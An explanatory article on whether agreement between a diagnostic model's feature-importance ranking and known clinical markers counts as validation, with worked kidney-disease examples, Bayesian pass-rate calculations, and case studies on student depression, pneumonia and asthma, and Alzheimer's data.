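# Can feature-importance rankings validate a medical diagnostic model?

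## What does a feature ranking measure, and what does clinical validation ask for?

A diagnostic model is a formula or computer program that uses measurements on a person to estimate the probability that they have a particular disease. Many such models use tabular data, in which each row is a person, each column is a feature, such as age or a blood test result, and a last column records whether doctors diagnosed the disease. Researchers fit the model to people whose diagnosis they know, then apply it to people whose diagnosis they don't. Older models are regressions with a handful of terms, but newer ones are often ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, where nobody can see at a glance which features matter. Researchers therefore compute a feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to the output, and rank the features by it. Medical papers often compare the top of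 this ranking with the markers clinicians already know, and present a match as support for the model.

How much support a match gives depends on what the ranking measures and on what validation means in medicine. Both have fairly exact definitions. To illustrate them, the table shows eight invented people, four of whom have chronic kidney disease.

| Person | Kidney disease | Age (years) | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Muscle mass (kg) | Haemoglobin (g/dL) |
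|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 68 | 0.7 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | no | 48 | 0.8 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | no | 60 | 1.0 | 28 | 14 |
| 4 | no | 56 | 1.1 | 32 | 15 |
| 5 | yes | 74 | 0.9 | 20 | 12 |
| 6 | yes | 54 | 1.0 | 24 | 13 |
| 7 | yes | 66 | 1.2 | 28 | 14 |
| 8 | yes | 62 | 1.3 | 32 | 13 |

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. Its level rises when the kidneys fail, but it is also higher in people with more muscle. Haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, tends to fall in kidney disease.

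### Differences between groups, one feature at a time

The traditional way to find markers is to compare the values in one column between patients and controls (people without the disease). The gap between the two groups is called the univariate group difference. In the table, mean creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL among patients and 0.9 among controls.

Cohen's d expresses such a difference in units of the spread within the groups:

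d = (mean of patients − mean of controls) / within-group standard deviation

The standard deviation of creatinine is 0.183 in each group, so d = 0.2 / 0.183 = 1.10. A typical patient's creatinine is a little more than one standard deviation above a typical control's.

The t-test divides the same difference by its standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. With n people in each group, t = d × √(n/2). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two populations had the same mean. For creatinine, with four people in each group, t = 1.10 × √2 = 1.55 and the p-value is about 0.17, which most journals would not count as significant.

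A feature with a tiny difference, d = 0.05, measured in 10,000 patients and 10,000 controls, gives t = 0.05 × √5000 = 3.54 and a p-value of about 0.0004. For the creatinine column, d = 0.05 would be a gap of 0.009 mg/dL, about one percent of a normal value. The p-value is small because the sample is large. It is good evidence that the difference isn't exactly zero, but no evidence that the feature can distinguish patients from controls.

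The AUC (short for area under the curve) measures that ability directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a higher value than a randomly chosen control, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the difference between a random patient and a random control is also normal, and its standard deviation is √2 times larger. Hence

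AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The derivation appears in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, together with a version for unequal spreads. For creatinine the formula gives 0.78. Counting the sixteen possible patient–control pairs in the table gives the same figure: the patient is higher in twelve pairs and tied in one. For the feature with d = 0.05 the formula gives 0.514. Someone who guessed which of two people was ill from that feature alone would be right 51.4% of the time, against 50% for a coin.

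### What a fitted model gives weight to

A fitted model combines all the columns. The invented model for the table is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to obtain the log-odds of disease, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability:

log-odds = −2.55 + 10 × creatinine − 0.3 × muscle mass + 0.05 × age − 0.2 × haemoglobin

A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. Each regression coefficient is the change in log-odds when its feature increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. An extra 0.1 mg/dL of creatinine adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7. Raw coefficients make a poor ranking because they depend on units. If muscle mass were measured in grams, its coefficient would be −0.0003, but the model's predictions would be the same.

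Tree models have no coefficients, so the classic substitute is gain, the total reduction in prediction error from all the splits on a feature. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used two tiny trees to show that a feature's gain can fall when its influence on the output rises. Suppose the first tree gives a risk score of 80 to people who have both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, and all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The tree splits on fever first, which cuts the mean squared error from 1,200 to 800, a gain of 400. It then splits on cough, which cuts the error to 0, a gain of 800. The second tree is the same except that everyone with a cough gets 10 extra points. Cough now matters more, so the fitting procedure splits on it first, for a gain of 625, and fever collects the remaining 800. Cough now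 ranks below fever because whichever feature is split on last gets credit for their joint effect.

Permutation importance avoids this by looking only at the model's errors. The researcher shuffles one column among the people, leaves the rest alone, and records how much accuracy the model loses. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as a difference in expected loss, where the loss is any measure of prediction error:

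importance of feature j = E[loss with column j shuffled] − E[loss with the original data]

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the ratio of the loss with the feature scrambled to the loss with it intact, instead of the difference. A ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on it.

In the invented table, the model classifies all eight people correctly with a cut-off at 50%. If we swap the creatinine values of persons 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5, it classifies only four correctly. Swapping muscle masses in the same way also leaves four correct, while swapping ages or haemoglobin values changes no classification. Another shuffle would give somewhat different numbers, so researchers repeat the procedure and average the results. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package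 for feature importance, describes a side effect of shuffling, which is that it breaks the feature's link with the other features as well as with the disease. After the swap, person 1 has the creatinine of the largest person in the table and the muscle mass of the smallest.

The SHAP value is now perhaps the most familiar attribution in medical papers. It comes from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features. Start from the model's average output over the population, reveal one person's features one at a time, and note how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so average over all orders. For a model with M features, the SHAP value of feature j is

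φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that doesn't contain j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The factorials give the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

In the second fever-and-cough tree, the average output is 25, and a person with both symptoms scores 90. If cough is revealed first, the expected score rises from 25 to 50, and fever then raises it to 90. If fever is revealed first, the score rises to 45, and cough then raises it to 90. Cough adds 25 in one order and 45 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, 35. Fever adds 40 and 20, so its SHAP value is 30. The two values sum to 65, the difference between 25 and 90, and cough ranks above fever, as it should. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP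 is the only way of splitting the output into a sum over features that always adds up exactly like this, gives a missing feature zero, and never lowers a feature's score when the model comes to depend on it more.

For a linear model the order makes no difference, provided that v(S) averages the unknown features over the whole population. (The alternative is to average only over people who share the known values, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.) The formula then collapses to

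φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the coefficient and xⱼ the person's value.

Person 5 is a 74-year-old with kidney disease, little muscle and a creatinine level that looks normal. The means over all eight people are 1.0 mg/dL for creatinine, 26 kg for muscle mass, 61 years for age and 13.5 g/dL for haemoglobin.

- Creatinine: 10 × (0.9 − 1.0) = −1.0
- Muscle mass: −0.3 × (20 − 26) = +1.8
- Age: 0.05 × (74 − 61) = +0.65
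- Haemoglobin: −0.2 × (12 − 13.5) = +0.3

The sum is +1.75. Adding it to the average log-odds over the eight people, which is 0, gives the model's output for person 5 as 1.75, a probability of about 85%. The starting point has to be this average. Lundberg and Lee's printed statement of the linear case starts from the intercept instead, which would wrongly give −2.55 + 1.75 = −0.80 for this person.

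A SHAP value applies to one person's prediction. To rank features for the whole model, researchers take each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over everyone, and the usual bar chart in a medical paper shows these means. Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis* that the mean has the same units as the prediction. In their model of blood pressure, age moved the prediction by 5.86 mm Hg on average. In the invented table, ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value gives a very different order from ranking them by group difference.

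| Feature | Mean, controls | Mean, patients | Cohen's d | AUC of the feature alone | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 14 | 13 | −1.22 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Creatinine | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Age | 58 | 64 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Muscle mass | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Haemoglobin separates the groups best (its AUC counts a lower value as the sign of disease) but ranks last in the model. Muscle mass doesn't separate them at all but ranks second. This can happen in an ordinary model without any arithmetic error, because the d column describes each feature alone, while the last column describes learned importance, a feature's average contribution in a model that uses all the features together.

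An explanation's plausibility is how well it fits what experts already believe, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes.

### What clinical validation requires

Regulators use "validation" to mean something much broader than either column. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, divides the clinical evaluation of medical software into three steps in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017).

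Valid clinical association is the extent to which the software's output corresponds to the condition it is meant for, and to which clinicians accept that link or research supports it. Developers can show it with the literature, professional guidelines, or new studies. For the kidney model, the output is the estimated probability, not the list of features behind it.

Analytical validation establishes that the software processes its input correctly and produces accurate, repeatable output. That includes handling units correctly. Many laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, where 0.9 mg/dL becomes about 80. A program that put 80 into the formula above would give person 5 log-odds of nearly 800, but the coefficients, and any importance ranking from the original data, would be unchanged.

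Clinical validation, in the narrow sense of the third step, is evidence that using the output achieves its purpose in the target population and context of care. IMDRF expects developers to test the software on the people it is meant for and to show that users can reach clinically meaningful results with it. Its example measures include sensitivity (the share of people with the disease the test flags), specificity (the share of people without the disease the test clears) and the number of patients a clinician must treat for one to benefit.

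The document is not a regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as guidance in December 2017 and withdrew that guidance in January 2026. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), the FDA gave no reason for the withdrawal at the time, and the guidance had never changed what companies must submit. The three steps are still a convenient summary of the evidence to collect.

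Most of the terms statisticians use to evaluate prediction models fall under the third step. Discrimination is how well the model's output separates people with the disease from people without it, and the usual measure is the AUC. In the invented table, every patient scores higher than every control, so the AUC is 1.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequency of disease. For example, about 20 in 100 people given a risk of 20% have the disease. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated, so reporting guidelines for prediction models recommend reporting both. Suppose the kidney model is well calibrated in a hospital where half the people tested have kidney disease, and is then used in a general practice where one in twenty does. If patients and controls otherwise look the same in both places, the correct log-odds are lower for everyone by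 ln 19, or 2.94. Person 5's risk is then about 23%, but the model still gives 85%. The AUC doesn't change because people stay in the same order by risk. The intercept is now wrong, but all four coefficients are still right.

External validation would catch this by testing the unchanged model on patients from another place, time or population. By comparison, the perfect AUC on the eight people in the table is almost no evidence, because the example was built from those same eight rows.

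### Three separate questions

It helps to keep apart three questions that a paper with a feature ranking can easily run together.

Coefficients, gain, permutation importance and SHAP values all indicate, with varying success, which features a model uses. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues state that SHAP values measure a feature's importance to the model's predictions, not its importance in the real-world problem. The two can differ a good deal if the model is biased or overfitted.

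**What is associated with the disease?** Ewald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of association. A biomarker may help to predict the disease on its own, and it may still help once the doctor knows the other features. Haemoglobin in the invented table is clearly associated with kidney disease on its own, but it may not add anything to creatinine, muscle mass and age. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single importance score can reveal both kinds of association.

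Even when a model predicts well, its feature ranking may not reflect the causes of the disease. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients, specifying the causes of kidney disease, and fitted a tree-based model to the data. On 100,000 further simulated patients, the model was well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.80. Smoking was one of the causes, but it had the smallest effect on the predictions because it acted through hypertension, which was already a feature in the model. Insulin prescription didn't cause kidney disease in the simulation, but it had the strongest association because it stood in for diabetes, which the data didn't record. A clinician who read the ranking as a list of causes would have underrated smoking and mistaken insulin prescription for the main cause.

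Neither a feature ranking nor a table of group differences shows whether a model helps patients, because both leave out what happens after the model produces a number. A kidney model might rank creatinine first, discriminate well and be calibrated in the clinic where doctors use it, yet flag only people whose disease those doctors had already found. Finding out whether a model helps requires a study of what clinicians do with its output and how their patients fare.

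## Why is agreement with known clinical markers taken as evidence for a model?

Few developers go on to study how patients fare, but many compute a feature ranking. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers explained their model in 64 of the studies, usually by ranking its features after training. Only 38 studies reported calibration, 27 external validation, and three a prospective evaluation, in which patients are followed forward in time. A ranking needs no new patients and only a few lines of code, so it's easy to add to an accuracy figure.

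The share of studies that include an explanation varies a lot between fields. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviews models for surgical patients. Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues (2026) review models of lifestyle and health in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* deals with models for kidney disease.

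| Field | Studies reviewed | Studies with an explanation method | Of these, studies using SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis in intensive care | 75 | 64 (85%) | most common method, no count |
| Lifestyle and health | 65 | 22 (34%) | 21 |
| Surgery | 190 | 56 (29%) | 26 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 16 (9%) | 7 |

*Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included only models that came with an explanation, so it doesn't give the share of all models that have one. Among the 47 opaque models whose developers named an explanation method, 27 were explained with SHAP and seven with permutation importance, the next most common method.

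These are counts of rankings, and not everyone who computes a ranking uses it as evidence for the model. Those who do may do so in a single sentence. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports that systolic blood pressure ranked highest in its risk model, followed by diastolic blood pressure and cholesterol, and remarks that this order "aligns with clinical knowledge".

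### The argument and its three strengths

Written out in full, the agreement argument runs like this:

1. The model's ranking has certain features at the top.
2. Those features are known markers of the disease.
3. A model would have known markers at the top only if it had learned how the features really relate to the disease.
4. So the model is valid.

The argument depends mostly on line 3, which people who use the argument defend with very different degrees of confidence. Some say that agreement validates the model. Others say only that agreement makes the model more likely to be sound, meaning that its predictions rest on relationships that will hold for its intended patients. The most cautious claim is that disagreement is a warning.

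*Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025) computed SHAP values for 500 randomly selected people, took the three most influential factors for each disease, and searched the medical literature for strong correlations between those factors and the disease. The stated purpose was to "demonstrate the trustworthiness" of the models, which comes close to claiming validation.

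The best argument for counting this agreement as evidence is that earlier research has already provided part of the model's external validation. Researchers have usually seen a known marker's association with the disease in many hospitals, over decades, with different laboratories and patients. A model that relies on such markers uses associations that already hold beyond its own dataset, whereas a model that relies on the code of the ward where a nurse drew the blood may fail in the next hospital.

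The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a ranking shows the order of features, not the size of anyone's risk. The invented kidney model still ranks creatinine first in the general practice, where it greatly overstates people's risk. The usual bar chart also omits the direction of each effect. In a linear model, reversing the sign of a coefficient flips the sign of every person's SHAP value for that feature but doesn't change the mean absolute value, so a kidney model that treated high creatinine as a sign of health would have the same bar chart. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, a review of models for liver surgery, cautions that explainability "should not be equated with causality or clinical validity".

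The more modest claim is that agreement raises the probability that the model is sound. Line 3 then becomes the weaker statement that sound models rank known markers at the top more often than unsound ones do. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* is compatible with this use. It advises using SHAP only after choosing a model with robust calibration and showing its clinical usefulness through decision analysis, so the ranking adds to other evidence and doesn't have to replace it.

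Agreement with known clinical markers is the strongest evidence for a model when the dataset contains a variable that would expose a specific fault. Suppose the records used to train a kidney model include the number of dialysis sessions each person has had. The model could score very well by recognising people whom doctors are already treating for kidney failure, and dialysis would then top the ranking. If creatinine tops it instead, the developers can rule that fault out. Agreement supports the model roughly to the extent that it rules out such faults, so it is weak evidence if no variable in the dataset would look odd at the top.

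Treating a mismatch as a warning requires much weaker assumptions than treating a match as evidence for the model. If sound models almost always rank known markers at the top, then a model that doesn't, or that has a marker working in the wrong direction, deserves a closer look before anyone uses it. Someone can accept this and still think that a match proves nothing.

In some fields, a mismatch with known markers can be strong evidence against a model even though a match is only weak evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 200 models are sound, and that the known markers rank at the top in 98% of the sound models and 80% of the unsound ones. Then 98 sound and 80 unsound models match, so a match raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 98/178, or 55%. The other 2 sound and 20 unsound models don't match, so a mismatch lowers that probability to 2/22, or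 9%. However, the check misses the 80 unsound models that match.

### The student depression study

Washton, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying predictors of student depression through validated machine learning pipelines*, defend the agreement argument at unusual length. They call feature importance "a critical validation tool" for assessing whether a model is clinically plausible, because a model that has genuinely learned from the data should produce a ranking in line with established clinical knowledge. By itself, that premise supports treating a mismatch as a sign of trouble, but not treating a match as evidence that a model is sound, since unsound models may match as well. Washton and colleagues nevertheless use the comparison both to reject one model and to endorse another.

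Their dataset has 27,901 student records from Kaggle, a website for sharing data, with 58.5% of them labeled "depressed". They trained six standard algorithms and two versions of RUSBoost, a method that builds small decision trees one after another. Each tree learns from a sample balanced between the two classes, with extra weight on the records that earlier trees got wrong. Pipeline A used fixed settings. For Pipeline B, they tried 36 combinations and kept the one with the best accuracy on a validation set.

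They then plotted learning curves, which show accuracy as the training data grows from 10% to 100%. They trusted a model only if its validation accuracy climbed steadily and the gap between training and validation accuracy narrowed. By this standard, they rejected all six standard algorithms and Pipeline A, and accepted Pipeline B.

Accuracy gave little reason to prefer either pipeline. Pipeline A correctly classified 83.44% of 4,185 held-out records, and Pipeline B 83.96%. The difference is 22 records, slightly less than the standard error of either figure. Logistic regression did better than both, at 85.0%. The rankings below give each score relative to the top feature.

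| Feature | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| History of suicidal thoughts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Academic pressure | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Financial stress | 0.179 | 0.309 |
| Age | 0.060 | 0.182 |
| Work or study hours | 0.015 | 0.127 |
| Dietary habits | 0.018 | 0.109 |
| Study satisfaction | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Grade average | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Sleep duration | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Family history of mental illness | 0.001 | 0.018 |

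Both rankings have the same top four features in the same order, so a researcher who compared only those features with the literature would have accepted both models. Washton and colleagues distinguished the models by their lower-ranked features. Pipeline A gave "near-zero" importance to sleep, family history and other documented correlates of depression, so they judged that it failed "a basic test of face validity". Pipeline B gave sleep and family history "smaller but non-negligible" scores, and they judged its ranking clinically coherent.

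For sleep duration and family history, a score of 0.001 counted as failing and 0.018 as passing, though even 0.018 is less than 2% of the top feature's score. Dietary habits also scored 0.018 in Pipeline A, where Washton and colleagues counted it among the near-zero features. They found a low score for family history hard to reconcile with clinical knowledge in Pipeline A, but in Pipeline B they thought it suggested that the pressures of medical training outweigh the risk factors that psychiatric epidemiology usually emphasises. They set no threshold in advance that would have prevented these inconsistencies.

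Pipeline B's importance may be spread more broadly because its search could choose up to 400 trees with up to 40 splits each, while Pipeline A had 150 trees with up to 20 splits. Extra splits give minor features more chances to gain some importance. Pipeline B did fit its training data more closely, at 85.4% against 83.65%. Its learning curve also wasn't quite as steady as the description suggests. In their sensitivity analysis, Washton and colleagues counted four drops in validation accuracy over the nine steps of the version they chose.

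The larger problem is that the students aren't real. Washton and colleagues explain that the dataset is synthetic and that an algorithm generated the depression label from weighted combinations of the other columns. A feature therefore ranks high if the formula gives it a large weight, allowing for how much the column varies. When the ranking matches the clinical literature, the match shows that the formula's writer and the clinicians hold similar beliefs about depression, probably because they have read similar things. It isn't evidence about patients, because the data didn't come from any. Real datasets can have a milder version of this circularity when doctors have used one of the inputs to make the diagnosis.

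The paper is inconsistent about where its data came from. It lists as a limitation that both the predictors and the depression outcome are self-reported, which can't be true if no human subjects were involved.

Synthetic data would allow a better test, which is to compare each ranking with the weights in the formula and see which model recovered the rule. If the formula gives sleep almost no weight, 0.001 is the more accurate score and the "implausible" model is the better one. Washton and colleagues compared the rankings with the literature instead.

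The formula also casts doubt on their reasons for rejecting logistic regression. They took its flat learning curve as a sign that it had gained nothing from 90% of the data. But logistic regression computes a weighted combination of the columns, so if the formula is a simple weighted sum, it's the natural model for this dataset. Ten percent of the training set is about 1,950 records, which is plenty for estimating 13 weights. A model with the right form should find the answer early and then show a flat curve.

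Washton and colleagues say that their findings need validation on real clinical data before they inform practice, but they also use the ranking to recommend that real institutions screen for suicidal thoughts, manage academic workload, offer financial support, and use shorter questionnaires built around the top features. The ranking gives no additional reason to screen students for suicidal thoughts, though doing so may well be a good idea.

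### The asthma rule

A much better example supports the warning claim. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system learned readable if-then rules from the data, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

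Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Most pneumonia patients with asthma would have gone straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care. They probably also sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing. The care was so effective that they were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

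A model with the rule that asthma lowers risk would have been dangerous in the job the team had planned for it, because the hospital might have sent asthma patients home as low-risk, without the treatment that made their risk low. High accuracy on test data would not have revealed this danger, because hospitals had given the asthma patients in the test set the same intensive care. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew how to repair that one fault, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned, so they used logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change that weight by hand.

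Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors returned to data from the project, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a death rate of about 11%. They fitted a model that produces one risk graph per feature, plus graphs for a few pairs of features, and it reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. They showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before editing the model.

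The graphs also showed that about 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever compiled the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

A feature ranking alone would not have revealed the asthma problem. Asthma is a known risk factor, so a high ranking would have counted as agreement with clinical knowledge. The conflict was in the direction of the effect, which the team could see in the rule and later in the graph.

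Medical knowledge of asthma was enough to make the result suspicious, but explaining it required knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients, which was not in the dataset. The team needed the explanation to choose a remedy. They would have had to correct the data if the cause had been a coding error, but the data were accurate, so they had to change the model or use it for something else.

Expert explanations of this kind are sometimes only guesses. In the 2015 model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may cause the first jump by changing people's activity and health insurance. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat the very old differently, or may be an artefact of the model. They propose training on another sample to see whether the jump persists, which is a better test than asking whether either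 explanation sounds right.

The warning can also be a false alarm. In the invented kidney table, muscle mass ranks second although patients and controls have the same average, and a clinician might reject a good model for that reason. The warning can also be missed unless someone with the right knowledge checks the ranking. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies that applied explanation methods to clinical tools, including tools for medical images. Only 18 reported involving clinicians in development or evaluation, and only 16 measured how faithfully the explanations reflected the model.

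Even when alarm about a model is justified, the model may still be right for some uses. Caruana points out that an insurance company forecasting deaths should want a model in which asthma lowers the risk, because its customers with asthma will keep getting prompt treatment and the forecast will be more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to send home should not use that model.

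## How often would an unsound model also rank the known markers first?

Checking a ranking against known markers is like a diagnostic test for the model, so its value depends on how often unsound models pass. The pass rates in the example of the 200 models, 98% and 80%, were invented, and real ones are hard to measure. But if an unsound model ranks features purely by chance, its pass rate can be calculated by simple counting.

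### How often a random ranking matches

Suppose a dataset has 13 inputs, as many as the synthetic student depression data, and 10 of them are known risk factors. The researchers count a ranking as a match if at least four of its top five inputs are known risk factors. If the ranking is random, all 1,287 possible sets of five inputs are equally likely to fill the top five places. In 252 of these sets, all five are known risk factors. In another 630, four are known and one isn't (210 ways to choose the four, times 3 for the odd one out). The chance of a match is therefore

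(252 + 630) / 1287 = 882 / 1287 = 69%

A model that had learned nothing about the disease would pass this test more than two-thirds of the time. If the researchers had required three known risk factors in the top five, it would pass 97% of the time.

Now suppose the dataset has 500 inputs, such as the levels of 500 blood proteins, and still only 10 known risk factors. Of the roughly 255 billion possible top fives, 103,152 contain at least four known risk factors, so the chance of a match is about 4 in 10 million.

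A hospital that records 13 variables for each patient does so because somebody thought they mattered. Most of the agreement between the model's top-ranked features and the known markers therefore comes from the choice of variables, which happened before anyone fitted a model.

The number of inputs counted as known risk factors also depends somewhat on how people look for evidence. The developers of the chronic disease models described earlier searched the literature for support after they saw each model's top three factors. Such a search will usually find a paper linking almost anything to a common disease. If it found support for 12 of the 13 inputs, every possible ranking would pass, because a top five could contain at most one unsupported input.

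Trying several models has a similar effect. If a researcher produces three independent random rankings and reports the one that looks best, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.315³, or 97%. Rankings from the same data are rarely independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 69%.

### What a match does to a belief

Bayes' theorem turns these pass rates into a change of belief. If p is the probability that the model is sound before anyone looks at the ranking, s the share of sound models that match, and u the share of unsound models that match, then

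P(sound, given a match) = s × p / (s × p + u × (1 − p))

If the model has a 50% prior probability of being sound (p), and the known markers would rank first in 95% of sound models (s) and 68.5% of unsound ones (u, the unrounded result for 13 inputs), then a match raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 58%. A mismatch would occur in 5% of sound models and 31.5% of unsound ones, so it lowers the probability to 14%.

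The result depends heavily on the assumption that 95% of sound models match. Sound models can also fail the test, as the invented kidney model might because of muscle mass. If only 75% of sound models match, a match raises the probability that the model is sound to 52%, and a mismatch lowers it to 44%. Both changes are too small to affect a sensible decision about using the model.

The table keeps the 50% starting point and the 95% pass rate for sound models, and varies the inputs. (In the top row every ranking matches, so sound models pass 100% of the time.)

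| Inputs | Known risk factors | Random rankings that match | Probability sound after a match | Probability sound after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | 100% | 50% | mismatch impossible |
| 13 | 10 | 69% | 58% | 14% |
| 13 | 7 | 18% | 84% | 6% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 5% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.00004% | over 99.9% | 5% |

The bottom rows strongly support the agreement argument if the only alternative is pure chance. A model that picks four of ten known proteins out of 500 has almost certainly found something real in the data. But the calculation assumes that every unsound model ranks its inputs at random, and most don't. They learn from real patients, and their errors can leave the familiar markers at the top. Suppose that half of the unsound models with 500 inputs match for this reason. A match then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to only 66%, and adding more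 inputs wouldn't help. If only one in ten unsound models matches this way, the probability rises to 90%.

A better way to measure the pass rates would be to build models with and without a known fault and compare their explanations. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience*, training models to tell cats from dogs in photographs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. In one version of the data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so a model could use it to identify dogs. In another, half of each had it. The models trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern and 0.79 once the watermark no longer went with dogs, while the other models stayed at about 0.89.

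The explanations hardly distinguished the two groups of models. Five attribution methods, including a variant of SHAP, gave the watermarked area high importance whether or not the watermark had been useful for prediction in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in that importance, and its role in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues put this down to the watermark's sharp edges, which stand out to the attribution methods. Medical tables have no edges, so these percentages don't carry over to them. But the experiment does show that models can differ greatly in how well they generalise and still have almost the same explanations.

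### Inputs that doctors used to make the diagnosis

Incorporation bias occurs when a model's inputs include information that doctors used to make the diagnosis it predicts. Such a model will almost certainly rank known markers first, because a disease's diagnostic criteria are among its best-known markers.

Alzheimer's disease is a clear case. Many models of it use data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which follows volunteers in North America with brain scans, laboratory tests and memory tests. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) used ADNI records of 2,422 people, with 39 features, to train and test XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The model sorted people into three groups: cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment (a stage between normal ageing and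 dementia), and Alzheimer's disease. It correctly classified 93% of the 727 people held back for testing.

The sum of boxes from the Clinical Dementia Rating had by far the largest SHAP values. It is the total of six scores, in areas such as memory and problem-solving, that a clinician gives after interviewing the patient and someone who knows them well. The next largest values were for delayed recall (how much of a short story the person can repeat after a while), a composite score of cognitive tests, and the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test scored out of 30.

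A neurologist would find this ranking convincing. It also closely follows the rules ADNI used to assign people to groups. ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts* lists the Clinical Dementia Rating, the Mini-Mental State Examination, a delayed recall test and clinicians' judgement as the basis for its diagnoses. In the protocol for its second phase, ADNI (2010) set the limits below for new participants. The recall limits are for people with at least 16 years of education.

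| Group | Clinical Dementia Rating | Mini-Mental State | Delayed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 0 | 24–30 | 9 or more |
| Early mild impairment | 0.5 | 24–30 | 9–11 |
| Late mild impairment | 0.5 | 24–30 | 8 or less |
| Mild Alzheimer's disease | 0.5 or 1 | 20–26 | no limit in the summary criteria |

Clinicians derive the single global score in this table from the same six areas. ADNI's *Study Cohort Information* also requires normal participants to score 0 on the memory area and people with mild impairment to score at least 0.5. Everyone who enters the study with mild impairment therefore has a sum of boxes of at least 0.5.

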